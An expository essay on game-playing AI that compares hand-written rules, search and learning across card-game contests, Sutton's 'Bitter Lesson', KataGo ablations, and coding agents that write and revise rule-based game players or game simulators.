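Legends of Code and Magic is a small card game that Jakub Kowalski and Radosław Miernik designed for contests between programs. Each player first builds a deck of 30 cards and then fights with creatures and items, as in Magic but with simpler rules and no chance apart from the order of the cards. Kowalski and Miernik (2023), in *Summarizing Strategy Card Game AI Competition*, describe all six academic contests:

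| Contest | Winner | How it chose its plays | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Coac | Minimax-like search | 94.2% |
| Late 2019 | Coac | Minimax-like search | 89.9% |
| Early 2020 | Coac | Minimax-like search | 86.1% |
| Late 2020 | Chad | MCTS | 80.0% |
| 2021 | DrainPower | Simulated its own turn and the reply | 78.7% |
| 2022 | ByteRL | Learned policy, no search | 84.4% |

These are win rates against all the other entries, so a drop can mean the other entries improved. In the first contest, four of the six entrants followed rules and two searched. Coac finished 35 points ahead of the runner-up. It searched to a depth of three, used hand-written rules to discard unpromising moves, and scored the resulting positions with a hand-written evaluation function. It built its deck without search, by taking the highest card on a fixed list. A later version tried to predict the opponent's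 hand and did slightly worse, probably because the prediction left less time for search.

At first, entries that used networks did poorly, and the two in 2021 finished sixth and eighth of eleven. For 2022 the organisers changed the game so that every match had newly generated cards, because programs had been doing very well with fixed lists of good cards. Three of the four entries with networks then took the first three places, with 84%, 75% and 68%. A list of rules came fourth with 42%, just ahead of the remaining network at 41% and the only search-based entry at 39%.

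The 2022 table alone is weak evidence that learning had overtaken search, because the old programs were incompatible with the new rules and none of the earlier champions played. But ByteRL's developers also trained a version for the old rules. Kowalski and Miernik tested it against every program from 2021, and its win rate was more than 20% higher than the runner-up's.

Earlier learned players trained deck-building and fighting in turn, keeping one fixed while the other improved. *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Legends of Code and Magic) via End-to-End Policy* (2023) explains that ByteRL uses a single policy for both, so what it learns about fighting immediately affects the cards it chooses. *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Hearthstone) with Improved Techniques* (2023) adds that ByteRL trains against a mixture of its own earlier versions, which should make its policy harder to exploit. Even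 so, in 2024 Radovan Haluska and Martin Schmid showed that a player trained specifically against ByteRL could beat it consistently.

Some hand-written knowledge remained even among the 2022 winners. Inspirai, which placed third, used a learned policy for battles but chose its cards with a formula adapted from Coac's.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and a reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from such histories in a short essay of 2019, "The Bitter Lesson". His argument has four observations about AI research and one about computers:

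1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, such programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthroughs come from the opposite approach, which uses more computation through search and learning.
5. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so methods that can use more of it eventually win.

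Sutton concludes that people should build in methods for discovering knowledge rather than the knowledge they have already discovered. Computer chess and Go are among his main examples.

Sutton groups search with learning and contrasts both with hand-written knowledge. The history of Go fits his argument well. Programs using MCTS beat GNU Go, which relied on hand-written patterns, and AlphaGo Zero then beat programs that had learned from people. But his claim that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term is too strong. Phoenix often played better without its pawn structure routine, and the Magic expert's rules made worse playouts than weaker rules did. Chess also took a long time to fit his claim that progress from built-in knowledge eventually levels off. Deep Blue, which Sutton counts as a victory for search, used a detailed hand-written evaluation, and Stockfish was still getting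 stronger with a hand-written evaluation more than 20 years later.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in "A Better Lesson". He argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but that it had moved elsewhere, such as into the design of the network. Image-recognition networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture because their designers knew that an object looks the same wherever it is. Brooks also objected that learning needs enormous amounts of data and energy, and that the exponential fall in the cost of computing was already slowing. He concluded that people should count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

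AlphaGo Zero offers some support for the point about design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games. Switching to a newer type of layer made the program over 600 Elo points stronger, and combining the policy and the evaluation in a single network added about 600 more. The AlphaZero paper also notes that the original network suited Go because the same local patterns matter everywhere on the board, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes network design as the only place where AlphaZero still uses domain knowledge. However, Sutton's argument is mainly about advice on which moves are good, and none of these design choices provides that.

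KataGo provides a direct measurement. David Wu, who described the program in 2019, started from AlphaZero's method and added several improvements, some general and some specific to Go. He then removed them one at a time and estimated how much more computation the program needed to reach the same strength:

| Removed | Specific to Go | Extra computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the number of simulations per move | No | 1.37 times |
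| Forced exploration, with its effect removed from the training targets | No | 1.25 times |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well | No | 1.30 times |
| Predicting who will own each point, and the final score | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Inputs such as a group's liberties and capturing sequences | Yes | 1.55 times |

A group's liberties are the empty points next to it. If the effects multiply, the general improvements together saved a factor of about 3.6, and the Go-specific ones saved a factor of 2.6.

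Go knowledge therefore still helped a program that learned by self-play, in a form that let the network learn how to use it. The program receives liberties as an input, but no rule that it must save a group short of them. Predicting the owner of each point gives the program hundreds of results to learn from in every game instead of one. Neither sets a limit that the program would later have to overcome, so KataGo supports Sutton's second observation without contradicting the third.

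KataGo's training also bears on Brooks's point about total cost. KataGo surpassed the final version of ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. ELF OpenGo, an earlier copy of AlphaZero's method, had needed thousands of them for two weeks. If the factor of 2.6 from the shorter test runs applied to the whole training, KataGo would have taken about seven weeks without its Go-specific parts. That difference would matter more to someone with 30 processors than to a large company.

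## Rule-based players written by AI coding agents

AlphaZero and KataGo store what they learn in the parameters of a neural network. A *coding agent*, a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running it, can instead write what it learns about a game into an ordinary program. The language model's parameters stay fixed, and people can read and edit the program like any hand-written player.

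### Playing, reading replays and revising

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, calls the process *heuristic learning*. For a competitive game it works like this:

1. The agent reads the rules and writes a program that chooses moves.
2. The program plays some matches by itself, without calling the language model.
3. The agent reads the results and replays and looks for the cause of the losses.
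4. It edits the program, tests it again and makes notes for later.
5. It keeps the best version so far and goes back to it if a change makes play worse.

Weng argues that many rule systems failed because they took too much work to maintain, not because rules are weak. A rule added to fix one case breaks another, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. A coding agent can keep repairing the program and rerun the old tests after every change.

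His simplest example is Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. An early program by OpenAI's Codex agent predicted where the ball would come down and scored 387. It almost never missed, but the ball got stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks. The agent saw this loop in the gameplay video and added a rule that shifts the paddle's target after a long stretch without points, which raised the score to 507. Correcting the paddle's response to fast, low balls raised it to 839. Finally, the agent made the program drop the shift when the ball was close, which brought the score to the maximum of 864.

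The method did much worse on another video game, Montezuma. Its best unattended run scored 400 points by playing a prepared sequence of 86 actions, hardly reacting to events in the game.

### Twelve games against archived human programs

Tsinghua University holds an annual contest in which people write programs to play a newly invented game. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 12 of these games into a test called AAArena, with 1,920 archived programs written by people as opponents. The games include maze chases, tower defence and a battle between fish with hidden identities.

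The agent gets the rules, the leaderboard and the source code of the program ranked 40th. In each run it can play 128 matches against opponents of its choice and study the replays. It can also have its program evaluated 16 times against the whole field. Each evaluation gives an Elo rating and a rank, and the best rating counts. The agent can use unlimited computation between matches.

Seven systems took part. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, came first in six games, and no other system got a better rank in any game:

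| Game | Human programs | Separate rules | Rank of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 219 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 141 | 308 | 1 |
| Rollman | 64 | 312 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 112 | 347 | 1 |
| AntWar | 114 | 368 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 111 | 426 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 170 | 439 | 1 |
| Generals | 197 | 461 | 10 |
| Miracle | 253 | 581 | 6 |
| Dorado | 323 | 616 | 2 |
| LOTA | 200 | 684 | 15 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 1,008 | 5 |

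Opus 5.5 came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules but in only one of the six with the longest. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents find it harder to turn long rules into good play. That is plausible, but the games with longer rules also had more opponents (222 on average, versus 98), and a larger field is likely to have a stronger winner. Long rules also don't necessarily make a game hard to play well. By the same count, chess has 238 rules and Go only 125.

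First place here means a higher rating than every human-written program, which does not require beating the best one directly. The agents also developed their programs against the same opponents that determined the final rank, and the rating is the best of up to 16 attempts, which favours lucky results. It is still impressive that one system ranked first in six unfamiliar games.

Yang and colleagues tripled both budgets for GLM-5.3, a model from the company Z.ai, in four games where it had not come first. With more matches, it rose from 26th to 19th in Miracle and from 9th to 6th in AntWar2, but stayed 17th in Generals and 22nd in LOTA.

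Yang and colleagues also tested which kinds of feedback help. GLM-5.3 did better in all three games tested when it received full replays than when it learned only whether it had won. But results vary a lot between runs. Two Pacman comparisons include what appears to be the same setup, which came fourth in one, with a rating of 2,097, and first in the other, with 2,704. The evidence that other players' replays help is even less certain. In Miracle, GLM-5.3 came 15th after studying them, compared with 26th in the main test, where it studied its own. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that other players' games can help an agent that has stopped improving, but GLM-5.3 also came 15th in another run where it studied its own replays.

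### From 41st to second in Dorado

In Dorado, two players each defend a base and recruit heroes. Heroes mine gold, which pays for upgrades and more heroes. A player wins by destroying the other base. If both bases survive to the turn limit, the player whose gold and heroes are worth more wins.

GLM-5.3's program started in 41st place. These are the revisions that improved it:

| Evaluation | Change to the program | Elo | Rank |
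|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keep mining, and attack only a weakened base | 1,782 | 36 |
| 4 | Defend with every hero against a serious threat | 1,801 | 35 |
| 6 | Also count recent damage to the base as a serious threat | 1,803 | 35 |
| 8 | Stop counting dead heroes as miners, and spread the others out | 1,863 | 29 |
| 9 | Spread them out more strongly | 1,978 | 18 |
| 10 | Keep track of when each mine is open | 2,040 | 14 |
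| 11 | Spend upgrades on two main heroes | 2,188 | 3 |
| 16 | Counterattack with one hero, but only after a sustained attack | 2,210 | 2 |

The changes to attack and defence made little difference at first. The program began to rise in the rankings when the agent improved its mining. Several heroes at one mine produce no more gold than the best of them would alone, so the program applied a penalty to a mine for each hero already there. Between the eighth and ninth evaluations, the agent raised this penalty from 2,000 to 5,000, and the program moved from 29th to 18th.

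Two other changes dropped the program below its starting rank. It fell to 46th with a team of four heroes, and to 43rd when it used an ability called Sacrifice without any conditions. Each time, the agent went back to its best version before trying something else.

These changes are ordinary programming work, such as fixing a counting error, adjusting a weight or adding a condition. The agent could make them quickly because each evaluation against 323 opponents showed whether a change had helped. The Magic and Scopone rules were written without comparable feedback.

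### What AAArena does not compare

The agents could write any kind of program, but most didn't write one that searches. Yang and colleagues sorted the code of the 84 best programs, one for each system and game, and found that rules and scoring formulas made up 79% of it on average. Another 13% was graph search, which doesn't simulate the opponent but does things like find the shortest path across a map. Code that simulates future play made up more than 10% of the code in only seven programs, all for AntWar, AntWar2 or Generals.

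No system came first in any of those three games, but this doesn't show that looking ahead was a mistake, since the agents may have turned to it because simple rules weren't working. The share of code used for search is also a poor measure of its importance, because a few lines can decide every move.

Yang and colleagues classified only the AI-written programs. The human-written ones may also use search, so AAArena's comparison of the two groups is not a test of rules against search. Agents also don't always keep the approach they start with. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model that revised whole strategy programs and added look-ahead to code that had none.

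### Writing the simulator instead of the player

A language model can also write a simulator of the game, called a *code world model*, and leave the choice of moves to a standard search. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of it being played five times. Gemini wrote a simulator, automatic tests compared it with the records, and Gemini corrected the errors. For games with hidden information, it also wrote code to guess what was hidden. MCTS or ISMCTS then ran 1,000 simulations per move on this code.

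The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. These are the results over 200 games each, from the search player's side:

| Game | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| New variant of tic-tac-toe | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| New variant of chess | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
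| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

Players were not given a list of legal moves, and a player that failed to make a legal move forfeited the game. The backgammon result therefore shows only that Gemini couldn't follow the rules reliably, and the chess result shows little more. Connect Four and the tic-tac-toe variant are much better evidence that search accounted for the results. In Hand of War, the search player lost, and 50 of its 118 losses were forfeits.

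Three more games were scored in points. Lehrach and colleagues count Gin Rummy among their successes, but Gemini forfeited almost every game. The simulator was also poor. After 500 attempts at correction, it reproduced only about 75% of the test transitions (steps from a position and a move to the next position). The player with this simulator forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the real rules.

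### A simulator that passes its tests and still loses

The backgammon simulator reproduced more than 99.9% of the test transitions, but the search that used it won only 7% to 8% of its games against the same search with the real rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two searches as similarly good in every open-information game. This is clearly wrong for backgammon, and they don't explain the result.

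Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how a simulator can pass its tests and still weaken the search that uses it. He first repeated the basic comparison in Connect Four, where search on a simulator written by a language model beat the same model by 29 games to 1. He then added a rule to a small war game that whoever has more material at the move limit wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones, so a simulator that omits it can pass every test based on random games. In 4,800 games, search with such a simulator scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for search with the complete rules in the same seat.

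If a missing rule comes up in a fraction r of random games and the test uses N of them, the expected damage is

loss in score from the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

The second factor is the probability that the rule never comes up in testing. With r at 2.5%, this probability is 88% for five games and 8% for a hundred. Such a rule would come up much sooner in test games between good players.

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the models correctly wrote code for the rules they were given, but they did not work out an unstated rule from recorded games, even when more examples of it were added. A complete description of the game was therefore more useful than additional data.

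### The same AI-written rules with and without search

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* comes closest to a direct test of AI-written rules against search. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote rules for rating moves in ten games, along with evaluation functions and a general search method based on MCTS. One player simply made the move that the rules rated highest. The other used the same rules to guide a search. The table gives the search player's average score over five independently developed sets of programs, counting a draw as half a win:

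| Game | 100 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| Checkers | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Othello | 89.0% | 100.0% |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Shogi | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Hex, 13×13 | 57.3% | 97.1% |
| Go, 9×9 | 83.9% | 93.8% |
| Go, 13×13 | 85.8% | 92.9% |
| Bridge | 60.1% | 66.5% |
| Hearts | 44.9% | 46.1% |

The search player won clearly in most of the board games, as expected from the policy improvement argument. But it also had the evaluation functions, so part of its advantage came from extra knowledge.

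In Hearts, search did not help. The paper attributes the poor results of three of the five sets to strategy fusion. The other two had good rules for avoiding penalty cards and beat the weakest setting of Xinxin, a specialised Hearts program, with or without much help from search.

In chess, deeper search can make play worse when the evaluation is flawed. One set of programs rated winning positions lower as the game approached a draw under the fifty-move rule. With more simulations, the search increasingly avoided slow but winning plans and repeated moves instead. Its score against the same rules without search fell from 68% with 100 simulations to 39% with 1,600.

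Even with search, these programs were weaker than specialised ones. Against Stockfish at its lowest skill setting, limited to 1,000 positions per move, the chess players averaged at most 7%. The best result in any board game was about 41%, against the weakest setting of an Othello program.

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) makes a similar comparison in ten modern board games, including Splendor and Carcassonne, but doesn't say that an AI wrote the rules. Each match had one test player and two language models that chose their moves directly. A player that followed fixed scores for each action averaged 10.0%, while ISMCTS with the same scores in its playouts averaged 44.6%. The fixed-score player also made a random move one time in ten, which probably made it lose some games. Each average comes from only 60 matches, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.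 The percentages are consistent with a count of how often the test player finished ahead of each opponent. If that is what they measure, the language models did slightly better than the search, so beating Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is weak evidence of how a search would do against newer models.
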